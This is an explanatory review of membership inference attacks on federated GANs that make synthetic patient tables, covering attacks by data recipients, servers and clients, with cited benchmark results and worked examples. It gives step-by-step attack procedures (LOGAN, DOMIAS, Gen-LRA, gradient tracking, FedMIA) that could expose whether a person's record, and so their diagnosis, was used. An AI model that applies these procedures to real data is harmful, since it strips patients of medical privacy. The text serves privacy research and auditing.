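# Membership inference attacks on federated GANs, and how differential privacy and homomorphic encryption defend against them

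## Training a GAN across several data holders, and what a membership attack asks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce synthetic data, meaning artificial records that statistically resemble a set of real ones but are not meant to describe any real person. Organisations that are not allowed to pool their records can still train one GAN jointly through federated learning, in which they exchange model parameters instead of records. However, a trained model can retain information about the records it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record uses this information to infer whether the record was in the training data. Differential privacy counters this by adding random noise during training, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of any result. Homomorphic encryption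 lets a server add up the participants' contributions while they are encrypted, so that it cannot read any single one.

Suppose three hospitals hold records of patients with the same disease: 6,000 patients at the first, 3,000 at the second and 1,000 at the third. The hospitals record the same attributes (age, blood counts, treatment, outcome) for different people, so the data form a row-split table. In a column-split table, they would hold different attributes of the same people. None of the hospitals may send its rows elsewhere, but they want one synthetic table that outside researchers can use. Isasa, Catalina and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation Under Horizontal Federated Learning Environments*, simulated such a project for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer rare enough that data are scarce and scattered. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro (2024), in *A Systematic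 Review of Federated Generative Models*, compared nearly 100 papers and listed the privacy of models for tables among the area's unsolved problems.

### The two networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the two networks against each other in a single objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

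Here $x$ is a real record, $z$ is a vector of random numbers, and $G(z)$ is the synthetic record that the generator $G$ makes from it. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a record is real. If it gives a real patient's record 0.9 and a synthetic one 0.2, the two terms are log 0.9 and log 0.8, which add up to about −0.33. A discriminator that could not tell the two apart would give both 0.5, for a total of about −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise the total and the generator's to lower it.

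Training alternates between discriminator steps and generator steps. A discriminator step takes a small batch of real records and a batch of synthetic ones, and adjusts $D$ to separate them better. A generator step takes only random vectors, passes them through $G$ and then $D$, and adjusts $G$ so that its output scores higher. Only the discriminator trains directly on patient records, because real records appear only in the first term of the objective, which does not contain the generator's parameters.

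Goodfellow and colleagues saw a possible statistical advantage in this, since training does not copy parts of the input directly into the generator's parameters. It protects privacy less than that suggests, because every correction to the generator comes through a discriminator trained on the patients' records. Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that the objective reaches its optimum exactly when the generator's distribution equals the data distribution. The hospitals have only 10,000 rows drawn from that distribution, and a generator that met the objective perfectly on those rows would reproduce them. Real training stops well short of that but moves the generator towards it. With finite data, fully optimising the discriminator at each stage also leads to overfitting, and an overfitted discriminator can score the patients it trained on higher than equally genuine patients it did not, which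 is the kind of difference an attacker looks for.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to train one model on scattered data is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed with mobile phones in mind. The data holders are the clients, and the party that coordinates them is the server. At the start of a round the server sends the clients its current parameters (with millions of phones it would pick a random fraction of them; with three hospitals it can use all three). Each client trains from that starting point on its own records, for an agreed number of passes, and returns the parameters it ends up with. This message is the client's update. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its records:

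$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $w_{t+1}^k$ are the parameters from client $k$, $n_k$ is its number of records and $n$ is the total. The three hospitals have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they return 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10 for some parameter, its new value is 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.28. The next round starts from there.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not always produce a usable network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers, with each network in a pair learning from a separate set of 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why all the data holders start each round from the same parameters.

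An update never contains more information than the records behind it, and generally contains much less, but that can still be a good deal. In the paper's example, a text model takes word counts as input, and the non-zero entries of a gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) reveal exactly which words a user typed. Private data is harder to recover from the sum of many gradients in a dense network, such as an image model, but summing them does not make the data safe.

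### Three ways to federate a GAN

A GAN has two networks, so its designers must decide which to share, and the simplest choice is to share both. In *FedGAN* (Rasouli, Sun and Rajagopal, 2020), each client trains its own generator and discriminator. Every $K$ steps, the server averages the clients' generators and, separately, their discriminators, weighted by data size. Synchronising every 20 steps uses a twentieth of the traffic of synchronising at every step. *FedGAN* proves that, under standard assumptions, the averaged parameters come to follow the same dynamics as a GAN trained on pooled data, even when the clients' data differ. It does not prove that the two end at the same point. In its experiments, quality was similar to that of a distributed GAN that communicated much more often. The paper left privacy noise to future work. Kamran, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called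 *FedGAN*, still averaged both networks to synthesise retinal images.

The alternative is to share only the generator. Triastcyn and Faltings (2019), in *Federated Generative Privacy*, kept each discriminator with its client, reasoning that the generator never comes into direct contact with data. *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) does the same because someone might be able to reconstruct private images from a discriminator's gradients. But each discriminator then learns from only one client's records, which could hurt the third hospital with its 1,000 patients. Fan and Liu (2020), in *Federated Generative Adversarial Learning*, measured how the choice of shared networks affected quality with two clients whose data had the same distribution. On handwritten digits, sharing the generator alone did about as well as sharing both networks. A separate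 classifier recognised the intended digit about 99% of the time, against 80% or less when the clients shared only discriminators or nothing. On colour photographs, sharing both was clearly better, with the generator alone in second place. Sharing one network also halves the traffic. In the algorithm as Fan and Liu print it, however, clients upload both networks in every case and the choice affects only what the server sends back, so such a scheme does not keep the discriminator from the server.

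Researchers disagree about which half is safer to send. *PS-FedGAN* (2023) instead has each client send its discriminator and keep its generator. The server then uses each discriminator to train a separate generator for that client.

A third design has no generator at the clients at all. In Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola's *MD-GAN* (2018) the server holds the only generator and each client holds a discriminator. An iteration runs as follows:

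1. The server generates batches of synthetic records and sends two of them to each client.
2. The client trains its discriminator on one of these batches and a batch of its own real records.
3. The client runs the other synthetic batch through its discriminator and sends back, for every value in every synthetic record, how a change in that value would change the error.
4. The server averages this feedback and adjusts the generator.

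At intervals each client also passes its discriminator to another client chosen at random, so that no discriminator overfits to one dataset. The design is meant to save computation and roughly halves the work at each client, but it can require more communication than averaging both networks. For colour photographs, with ten clients and batches of ten, Hardy and colleagues put each message from server to client at 0.23 MB, against 17.5 MB with averaging. The server sends 50,000 of the smaller messages but only 100 of the larger ones, so each client receives about 11.5 GB, against 1.75 GB with averaging. The smaller messages grow with the size of a record. A patient row may have 50 values, while one of these photographs has 3,072, so this design could well send less data than averaging when the records are rows in a table.

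### The membership game

A membership attacker must already have a person's record, or most of it, but can still learn something sensitive from the attack. The hospitals' table has no diagnosis column, but it includes only patients with the disease. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's age, blood group and admission date were in the training data has therefore learned that the neighbour has the disease. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, raised the same concern about health research, where belonging to the group of cases rather than the controls reveals a condition. The idea predates the machine-learning attacks. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that one can tell whether a given person's DNA is in a mixture even when that person supplied less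 than 0.1% of it.

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In the version of Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, it has five steps:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, it picks a record from the training set (a member); on tails, it draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set (a non-member).
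3. The challenger gives the record to the attacker.
4. The attacker, who can query the model and draw further records from the population, answers "member" or "non-member".
5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

The published game is defined for classifiers. For a GAN, the challenger would give the attacker a synthetic table, a generator, or the training updates, depending on what that attacker can access. Members and non-members come from the same population, so in the hospitals' case the non-members also have the disease, and the attacker cannot win by spotting a healthy person. The game therefore measures only what the attacker learns about membership from the model, beyond what anyone could have guessed without it.

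Most attacks produce a score, and the attacker answers "member" when it is above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Yeom and colleagues defined membership advantage as the first rate minus the second, which equals twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing gives zero. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. These measures are averages over everybody, and Carlini and colleagues used a thought experiment to show that such averages can hide differences between attacks. In a version with the hospitals' 10,000 patients and 10,000 non-members, attack A is always right for 20 people, 10 of them members, and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right with probability 50.05% for each person, which gives it the same expected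 accuracy as attack A.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| Membership advantage | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| AUC | 0.501 | 0.5005 |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

(The paper gives an AUC of about 51% for an attack like A, which looks like a mistake.) Attack A has exposed ten patients beyond doubt and attack B none, yet both look worthless by the first three measures. Only the last row shows the difference. With one false alarm allowed among the 10,000 non-members, A finds 11 members and B finds one. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and recent work such as *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUC as supplementary.

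Attacks on real models can also beat chance overall without reliably identifying members. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that flags records on which the model's error is small. They used a centrally trained image classifier, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. The attack's accuracy was 60% because it was good at recognising non-members. Of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members.

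*SoK* (Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a review with experiments on classifiers for tabular data, found that most attacks were only marginally better than guessing on average. However, against one type of centrally trained classifier, the same attacks flagged between 43% and 100% of the members whose combination of attributes was unique in the table. This fits the worry that a few people may be exposed but does not prove it, because the paper gives no false positive rate for those records, and an attack that flagged everyone would also score 100%.

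### Who can mount the attack

Three parties could play the attacker against the hospitals. The recipient is anyone who gets the finished synthetic table, or the generator itself, without having taken part in the training. The server combines the updates. The last is another client, say the third hospital, curious about patients at the first. What each can see depends on the design, and without encryption or noise it is this:

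| Design | Recipient | Server | Another client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average both networks | Synthetic table or final generator | Each client's generator and discriminator, every round | Averaged generator and discriminator, every round |
| Share only the generator | Synthetic table or final generator | Each client's generator, every round | Averaged generator, every round |
| One central generator | Synthetic table or final generator | The generator, and each client's feedback on synthetic records | Synthetic records, and another client's discriminator after each swap |

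The recipient of the trained model has the least information to work with, but no protocol can exclude the recipient, because the model is trained to be released. The server has more, because it can follow each hospital separately over many rounds. A client ordinarily receives only averages, but these give little protection when there are only three hospitals. If one hospital knows the averaging weights, it can subtract its own update and be left with a combination of just the other two. The swaps in *MD-GAN* expose more, because they give one client a network trained directly on another client's patient data.

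An honest-but-curious server or client follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives, which *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls a passive attack. An active attacker alters its messages to draw out more information. A successful membership attack on a federated model shows only that the person was in one of the holders' data. Identifying the holder takes a further step, which Pêra and colleagues list as a source inference attack. In this case, it would tell the attacker where the patient went for treatment.

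## Attacks by someone who sees only the synthetic data or the generator

Someone who receives only the hospitals' synthetic table, or the generator that produced it, can still exploit overfitting. An overfitted discriminator gives higher scores to the records it trained on, and training the generator on those scores moves synthetic records closer to them. A recipient can check whether synthetic records cluster around a particular person's record. The discriminator is usually discarded after training because it isn't needed to generate data, so a recipient who wants to use its scores has to train a substitute.

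*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) ranks attackers by what they can access. The weakest has only synthetic records. The next can also choose the random vector that goes into the generator, as a customer of an online service might. A stronger attacker has the generator's parameters, and the strongest has the discriminator as well. Researchers have tested these attackers almost entirely on models that one party trained on one dataset, so applying the results to federated GANs is partly inference.

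### Training a substitute discriminator

Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, published the first membership attacks on generative models. Their attacker has a pile of records and knows that *n* of them were in the training set, but not which. If the attacker has the GAN's own discriminator, the attack takes one step: score every record and name the *n* highest as members. An attacker who has only the generator's output proceeds as follows:

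1. Collect a large number of synthetic records.
2. Train a new GAN on them, as if they were the real data.
3. Score every record in the pile with the new GAN's discriminator.
4. Name the *n* highest-scoring records as members.

The new discriminator learns to recognise records like those the original generator produces. If that generator's output clusters around its training records, the discriminator should give those records high scores too.

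Hayes and colleagues measured success as the share of true members among the *n* records the attacker named. An attacker guessing at random would therefore score 10% or 20% in their tests, the share of candidate records that were members, rather than the usual 50%.

| Images | Training images | Guessing | With synthetic images only | With the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,323 | 10% | 40% | 100% |
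| Small colour photographs | 6,000 | 10% | 37% | 100% |
| Retinas | about 17,500 | 20% | 22% | 95% |

The retina test comes closest to the hospitals' case, and there the attack on synthetic images alone barely beat guessing. It reached 81% when Hayes and colleagues identified 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members to the attacker in advance. That figure may overstate how well the attack detects membership. The GAN's training images all showed moderate to severe eye disease and made up 19.7% of the collection. Since guessing scored 20%, the non-members were apparently the rest of the collection, with mild disease or none. An attacker with labelled examples of both groups could do well just by recognising the disease, a shortcut that the membership game rules out.

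The attack also needs a lot of synthetic data. Its best results without extra knowledge took 50,000 training steps with 32 synthetic images each, or 1.6 million images. An attacker can produce that many with access to the generator, but not with only a table of 10,000 synthetic rows.

### Measuring the distance to synthetic records

A more direct attack checks how close the synthetic records are to the person's own. Hayes and colleagues tried this with the average distance between a real image and many synthetic ones, and did no better than guessing. Most synthetic records are unrelated to any given person, and they dominate the average. Later attacks use only the synthetic records near the person's own.

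Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, counted them. Their score for a record $x$ is the share of the $n$ synthetic records $g_1, \dots, g_n$ that lie within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[d(g_i, x) \le \varepsilon\right]$$

The attacker has to choose the radius. Of the rules tried, the best was to use the median distance from the tested records to their nearest synthetic records. For images, a distance $d$ that compared a few dozen summary components worked better than one that compared the directions of edges.

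The attack revealed almost nothing about individuals when used against GANs. Hilprecht and colleagues trained each GAN on a tenth of a standard image collection, drew a million synthetic images from it, and gave the attacker 100 members and 100 non-members to sort. Accuracy was 51.6% on pictures of clothing and 51.3% on colour photographs. It rose to 70% on clothing, 65% on the photographs and 75% on handwritten digits when the attacker had to decide which of two sets of 100 images came from the training data. A signal too weak to expose one person can add up over a group. Hilprecht and colleagues envisaged the group test being used by a regulator who suspects that a company trained on a particular batch of records without permission.

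Chen and colleagues used the distance to the single nearest synthetic record instead of a radius. An attacker who has the generator can search directly for the random vector whose output comes closest to the person's record, using the generator's gradients to adjust the vector step by step. Against a GAN trained on 20,000 photographs of faces, the AUC was 0.53 with synthetic images only, 0.57 when the attacker could choose the random vectors, and 0.59 when the attacker had the generator's parameters. Hospitals therefore reveal less if they release a synthetic table but not the generator.

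Raw distance can mislead an attacker when a record is typical. Suppose an insurer holds the records of two patients and wants to know which was in the training data. Patient A is 67 and has blood counts typical of the disease, while patient B is 19 and has very unusual ones. The nearest synthetic row is at a distance of 0.2 from A and 0.9 from B, so an insurer that goes by distance picks A as the more likely member. But many people resemble A, so any good synthetic table has a row close to A whether or not A's record was in the training data.

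Chen and colleagues corrected for this by training a second GAN on similar records from other people and subtracting the distance between the target record and that GAN's nearest output. If that distance is 0.2 for A and 1.6 for B, the corrected scores are 0.0 for A and −0.7 for B. A lower score suggests membership, so B now looks more likely to be a member. The hospitals' table comes much closer to B than a table made without B's record would be expected to.

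They tested the corrected attack on two GANs: WGAN-GP, a general-purpose GAN, and medGAN, which was designed for patient records. Both were trained on intensive-care records that represent each patient as a list of 1,071 yes-or-no entries. The discriminator rows use the attack of Hayes and colleagues, and all values are AUCs.

| GAN | Attacker has | 64 patients | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
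| WGAN-GP | Synthetic records | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| WGAN-GP | Generator | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| WGAN-GP | Discriminator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| medGAN | Synthetic records | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| medGAN | Generator | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| medGAN | Discriminator | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

When a GAN is trained on few patients, an attacker who sees only the synthetic records can identify nearly all of them. With 8,192 patients, the attacker learns little on average. The design of the GAN can matter as much as the number of patients. At 1,024 patients, the attack on synthetic records works well against WGAN-GP and hardly at all against medGAN. Attacks that use the discriminator remain effective in all these cases. Hilprecht and colleagues found an even wider gap between the two kinds of attack on colour photographs, where an attack using the discriminator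 identified members with 98% accuracy although the generator's images were too blurry to show recognisable objects.

*TableGAN-MCA* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who, unlike in the usual attack, starts without anyone's record and picks out the synthetic rows most likely to match training rows exactly. Rows that occur often in the training data were at high risk of recovery, though this matters less for privacy when many people share the same row. Some unique rows were also at high risk.

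### Comparing synthetic data with reference data

Correcting for how common a record is turns out to be the most important improvement in this line of work. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, explained why an attacker needs it. A cluster of synthetic records may mean that the generator overfitted there, or only that many real people are like that, and the synthetic table alone cannot settle which. Their attack, DOMIAS, therefore assumes that the attacker also has a reference dataset of real people from the same population. An insurer might well have one in its own files. The attack has four steps:

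1. Fit a density model to the synthetic table, to estimate how thickly its records lie around any point.
2. Fit another to the reference data.
3. For each record $x$, divide the synthetic density by the reference density: $A(x) = p_G(x)/p_R(x)$.
4. Choose a threshold, for instance the median score of the tested records, and label those above it as members.

Suppose the insurer has the hospitals' synthetic table of 10,000 rows and a reference set of 10,000 other patients. It can crudely estimate the density around a patient by counting the rows within a distance of 2 and dividing by the number of rows in the table and the volume of that neighbourhood. Patient A has 300 synthetic rows and 290 reference rows nearby, while patient B has 12 and 3. The volume and the number of rows cancel in the ratio of the two densities, so the scores are 300/290 = 1.03 for A and 12/3 = 4 for B. If the median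 score is 1.1, the insurer labels B a member and A a non-member. Judged by synthetic density alone, A would have seemed far more likely to be a member, with 300 rows against 12.

The score of 4 does not mean that the odds of membership are four to one, and it depends heavily on which patients happen to be in the reference data. With six reference patients near B, the score would have been 2, and with only one it would have been 12. van Breugel and colleagues also found that small errors in the reference density can cause large errors in the score. An advantage of the ratio is that it stays the same if the attacker changes the units or takes logarithms of a column, because this affects both densities equally.

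Most of the DOMIAS tests attacked TVAE, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct records and has no discriminator. They used a table of about 40,000 heart-failure patients with 35 attributes, and included equal numbers of members and non-members. Of the 20% of patients to whom DOMIAS gave the highest scores, 86% were members, against 75% for the best of the earlier attacks. DOMIAS was especially successful against a small group of patients who took one kind of blood-pressure drug. Most of the earlier attacks made this group look safer than everyone else, because they looked for places where synthetic records are common. In another test, on eight kinds of generator, several of them GANs, DOMIAS beat the earlier attacks in most cases. With large training sets, though, every attack did little better than guessing on average.

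Good reference data may be hard to find for a rare leukaemia, but the attack still works with poorer data. In one experiment, the synthetic data described only diabetics, while the reference data also included other people. Using that reference data still worked better than using none, as long as the mismatch was moderate. In another experiment, on housing data, the attack did better with just the mean and spread of one column than with no reference information.

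Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, argued that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. It checks whether a person's record lies where synthetic data are unusually dense, when the attacker wants to know whether that record helped to produce the synthetic data. Their attack, Gen-LRA, fits a density model to the reference data $R$ and works out how likely it makes the synthetic data $S$. It then adds the person's record to the reference data, fits the model again and measures the improvement:

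$$I(x) = \log \hat{p}(S \mid R \cup \{x\}) - \log \hat{p}(S \mid R)$$

In practice, Gen-LRA counts only the synthetic rows nearest to $x$. With the crude density estimate from before, adding B's record raises the number of reference rows in the neighbourhood from 3 to 4. Each of the 12 synthetic rows there becomes about a third more likely, so the total improvement is 12 × log(4/3), or about 3.5. Adding A's record raises the number from 290 to 291, and the total improvement over 300 synthetic rows is only about 1.0. These scores are close to the density ratios of 4 and 1.03, and Ward and colleagues prove that Gen-LRA approximates a density ratio. But Gen-LRA adds up evidence over a whole neighbourhood, while DOMIAS relies on the estimate at a single point. In their tests on 1,525 synthetic tables, Gen-LRA ranked first more than twice as often as any other attack.

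To use any of these scores, the attacker has to choose a threshold, normally without any confirmed members to help set it. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) models the distribution of nearest-neighbour distances and uses it to convert a distance into a probability of membership. One version requires knowledge of the training data, so it suits a hospital checking its own table, while the other needs only auxiliary data without membership labels. Neither version uses shadow models, which are imitations of the target generator that an attacker trains with and without the person's record. The method was on average 200,000 times faster than attacks that use them.

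### Results across many tables

The early experiments used a handful of datasets, mostly of images. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on synthetic versions of 48 real tables, made by nine kinds of generator. The attacker had the synthetic table and a reference set but knew nothing about the generator. For each synthetic table, they recorded the best attack's result. The last column gives the result of a common check that compares how close the synthetic rows are to the training rows and to a reference set. A value of 0.5 should mean that the synthetic rows are no closer to one set than to the other, and higher values suggest copying.

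| Generator | Type | AUC of best attack | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% | Closeness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN | GAN with differential privacy (ε = 1) | 0.536 | 3.8% | 0.742 |
| N-Flow | Normalising flow | 0.538 | 3.7% | 0.754 |
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.544 | 3.9% | 0.752 |
| AdsGAN | GAN | 0.546 | 4.1% | 0.751 |
| Tab-DDPM | Diffusion model | 0.548 | 3.9% | 0.752 |
| TVAE | Variational autoencoder | 0.551 | 4.4% | 0.758 |
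| ARF | Random forests | 0.564 | 4.8% | 0.765 |
| TabSyn | Diffusion model | 0.569 | 5.8% | 0.758 |
| RealTabFormer | Language model | 0.594 | 7.2% | 0.774 |

GANs are among the generators that leak least here. This may be more because they fit the data less closely than because their design protects it, since generators that produced better synthetic data also leaked more. Chen and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for the GANs that best resisted their attacks on face images. A hospital that replaced CTGAN with a newer generator to improve quality might therefore increase the risk of leakage. Generators trained on smaller datasets also tended to leak more, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

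The absolute values are harder to interpret, because the best of ten attacks looks better than chance even if all ten are guessing. The benchmark set aside a tenth of each table as non-members, or 100 rows in a table of 1,000. At that size, the best of ten independent guessers would average an AUC of about 0.55. The effect is smaller for the real attacks, because they resemble one another, and for larger tables, but the 0.544 for CTGAN could still be mostly chance.

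The same problem affects Ward and colleagues' more alarming claim that an attacker could identify some members with certainty. They based it on the best attacks, which caught between 2.6% and 5.3% of members on average, depending on the generator, with no false positives. With 100 non-members, the best of ten random guessers would catch about 3% of members. PATE-GAN, with its strict privacy setting, had almost the same rate as the unprotected CTGAN (2.7% against 2.8%), which fits this explanation. The gap between RealTabFormer and the GANs is better evidence of leakage, since chance should help the attacks on every generator about equally.

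Each of the ten attacks had the highest AUC on some of the synthetic tables, and Gen-LRA had it on the most, 25%. The Data Plagiarism Index, which compares the numbers of synthetic and reference rows among a record's nearest neighbours, had an average rank of 3.6, ahead of Gen-LRA at 4.0 and a version of the LOGAN attack at 6.4. The three attacks with the best average ranks all use reference data. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) also found that no single attack is always best, and that combining the scores of several gives an attacker more reliable results. A hospital that tests its table with only one attack will often underestimate how well another would work.

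### Why closeness checks miss the risk

Many organisations check synthetic data before release by testing whether its rows are too close to the real ones, without running any attack. They may average the distance from each training row to the nearest synthetic row, or count exact copies. In the benchmark, the closeness check in the last column of the table had a correlation of only 0.225 with the AUC of the best attack, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that AUC.

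The check's values, averaged over all 48 tables, put the generators in roughly the same order as the attacks do. But the averages range only from 0.742 to 0.774, while a single generator's values typically vary by about 0.16 from one table to another, so very little can be concluded from one table's value. TabSyn and TVAE have the same average, although the attacks found more members in TabSyn's tables.

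Patient B is 0.9 from the nearest synthetic row and patient A is only 0.2, so a check based on distance makes B look safe. The check ignores how close the table would have come to B without B's record, which is the comparison that exposes B. Even if the check included this comparison, an average over 10,000 patients would hide a few people like B. Also, if there are several times as many training rows as reference rows, most synthetic rows will be closer to a training row than to a reference row by chance alone. This may be why every generator in the benchmark scored around 0.75, including the one with differential privacy.

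### What changes when the GAN is federated

A table from a federated GAN looks like any other to a recipient, but it mixes what the generator learned at all three hospitals. Even if the insurer's attack on patient B succeeds, the insurer therefore does not learn which hospital treated B, unless the record contains a clue such as a postcode.

Federation also increases the number of training records. The third hospital could train a GAN on only 1,000 patients by itself, but the hospitals have 10,000 together. For WGAN-GP on intensive-care records, the attack on synthetic data had an AUC of 0.89 with 1,024 training patients and 0.56 with 8,192. If a federated GAN behaves like a central one, joining protects the smallest hospital's patients the most.

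The federated GAN may not behave like a GAN trained on all 10,000 patients together. Each hospital trains on its own rows before the server averages the results, and if the hospitals share only the generator, the third hospital's discriminator learns from only 1,000 patients. It could overfit to them as badly as it would if the hospital trained a GAN alone, and pull the shared generator towards them. The server gives that hospital's update a weight of only 0.1, which should weaken the pull, but how much is an open question. The kind of patient also matters. If the third hospital specialises in young people, its patients will be a small and unusual group among the 10,000, like the heart-failure patients on whom DOMIAS worked best.

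The papers that introduced these attacks did not test them on federated GANs, and neither did the Synth-MIA benchmark. One exception is the HT-Fed-GAN paper, which ran a LOGAN-style attack on its own federated GAN for row-split tables. The findings on training-set size, unusual patients and closeness checks all come from centrally trained models.

A hospital that trains a GAN alone can delete the discriminator afterwards, but hospitals that federate by averaging both networks expose it to the server and to one another during training. Training on more patients may not offset this exposure, since WGAN-GP's discriminator still identified members with an AUC of 0.98 when there were 8,192 patients.

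## Attacks by the server or by another client during training

When the hospitals average both the generator and the discriminator, the server may receive hundreds of versions of each hospital's discriminator. It can keep them all, track how the discriminator's response to a particular patient's record changes, and compare the hospitals with one another. Someone who receives only the finished table can't do any of this. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, draw the same contrast for federated learning in general, and add that insiders can also alter the model during training.

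The server's simplest attack is to run patient B's record through each hospital's discriminator and compare how real it is rated. Shao and colleagues warn that sharing discriminators makes this possible. Suppose the first two hospitals' discriminators give B's record 0.52 and 0.55, and the third hospital's gives it 0.90. B is then probably a patient of the third hospital, so the server has learned both that B has leukaemia and where B was treated. Discriminator attacks on centrally trained GANs have high success rates, which suggests that this would work. But the studies that simulate a server or a client have mostly tested attacks on federated classifiers, which sort records into classes rather than generate new ones.

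### Following gradients over many rounds

An early study of this kind is that of Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. Their attack exploits the way neural networks learn. The loss is the model's error on a record, and each training step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on the training data. Once the model fits a record well, there is little left to correct, so that record's gradient is close to zero. A record that the model has never trained on usually has a larger gradient. The server uses the difference as follows:

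1. Save the parameters that a client uploads in several different rounds.
2. Run the person's record through each saved model, and compute the output, the loss and the gradient.
3. Feed the whole series into a separate attack network, which has learned from known members and non-members what each kind looks like.
4. Take the attack network's output as the probability that the record is a member.

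Nasr and colleagues tested this on federated classifiers with four participants. The table gives the attack's accuracy; guessing would score 50%. The last four columns are explained below, in the discussion of attackers who interfere with the training.

| Records | Server only watches | Client only watches | Server raises the loss | Server isolates a client | Server does both | Client raises the loss |
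|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharges | 66.4% | 62.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 66.4% |
| Shopping histories | 72.4% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 69.8% |
| Colour photographs | 79.2% | 72.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 76.7% |

The discharge records come closest to the hospitals' data. Each participant trained on 8,000 of them, and a server that only observed training classified 66.4% of the tested records correctly. The server already knew 4,000 of each participant's training records, but this may have helped only a little. On a model trained centrally on the same kind of records, the attack reached 68.3% when it knew some of the training records and 66.3% when it knew none.

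Later rounds reveal much more than early ones. On one photograph classifier, a server's attack accuracy was 57.4% when it saved five models from the first 25 passes through the data, and 85.1% when it saved five from between passes 100 and 300. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a network first learns features common to the whole dataset and only later learns the outliers. The effect is probably extreme here, since a centrally trained network of the same design correctly classified 99% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. Still, it gives the hospitals a reason to stop training once the synthetic data stop improving.

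### Comparing one client with the others

These accuracies are averages, so they do not show whether the server could be sure about any one patient. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured that directly, with an attack that also needs no known members. Ideally, the server would compare how likely a hospital's update is with and without B's record in its data. It cannot estimate the first probability, because it does not know which updates used the record. But if every patient attended only one hospital, at least some of the other hospitals' updates must have been made without B's record, and these show what such an update looks like.

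*FedMIA* first reduces each update to one number. The server computes the gradient $g_x$ of the shared model on the person's record $x$, and then measures how closely client $k$'s update $I_k$ points in the same direction:

$$M_k = \frac{\langle I_k, g_x \rangle}{\lVert I_k \rVert \, \lVert g_x \rVert}$$

An earlier attack, which *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes, declares a record a member if this similarity is well above zero. *FedMIA* instead asks whether it is high compared with the other clients. In each round $t$, the server fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to the other clients' values. It then finds the share of that distribution that lies below the target client's value, and averages this share over all $T$ rounds:

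$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_{\text{target}}^t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that in one round the similarities for patient B are 0.01 and 0.03 at the first two hospitals and 0.035 at the third. The first two have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the third is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its share is 0.93. If the share in another round is 0.69, the average is 0.81. The server decides that B was at the third hospital if this exceeds its threshold. The comparison has the same purpose as the reference data in DOMIAS. Patient A resembles many people, so all three updates may point towards A's gradient, and the third hospital's will not stand out.

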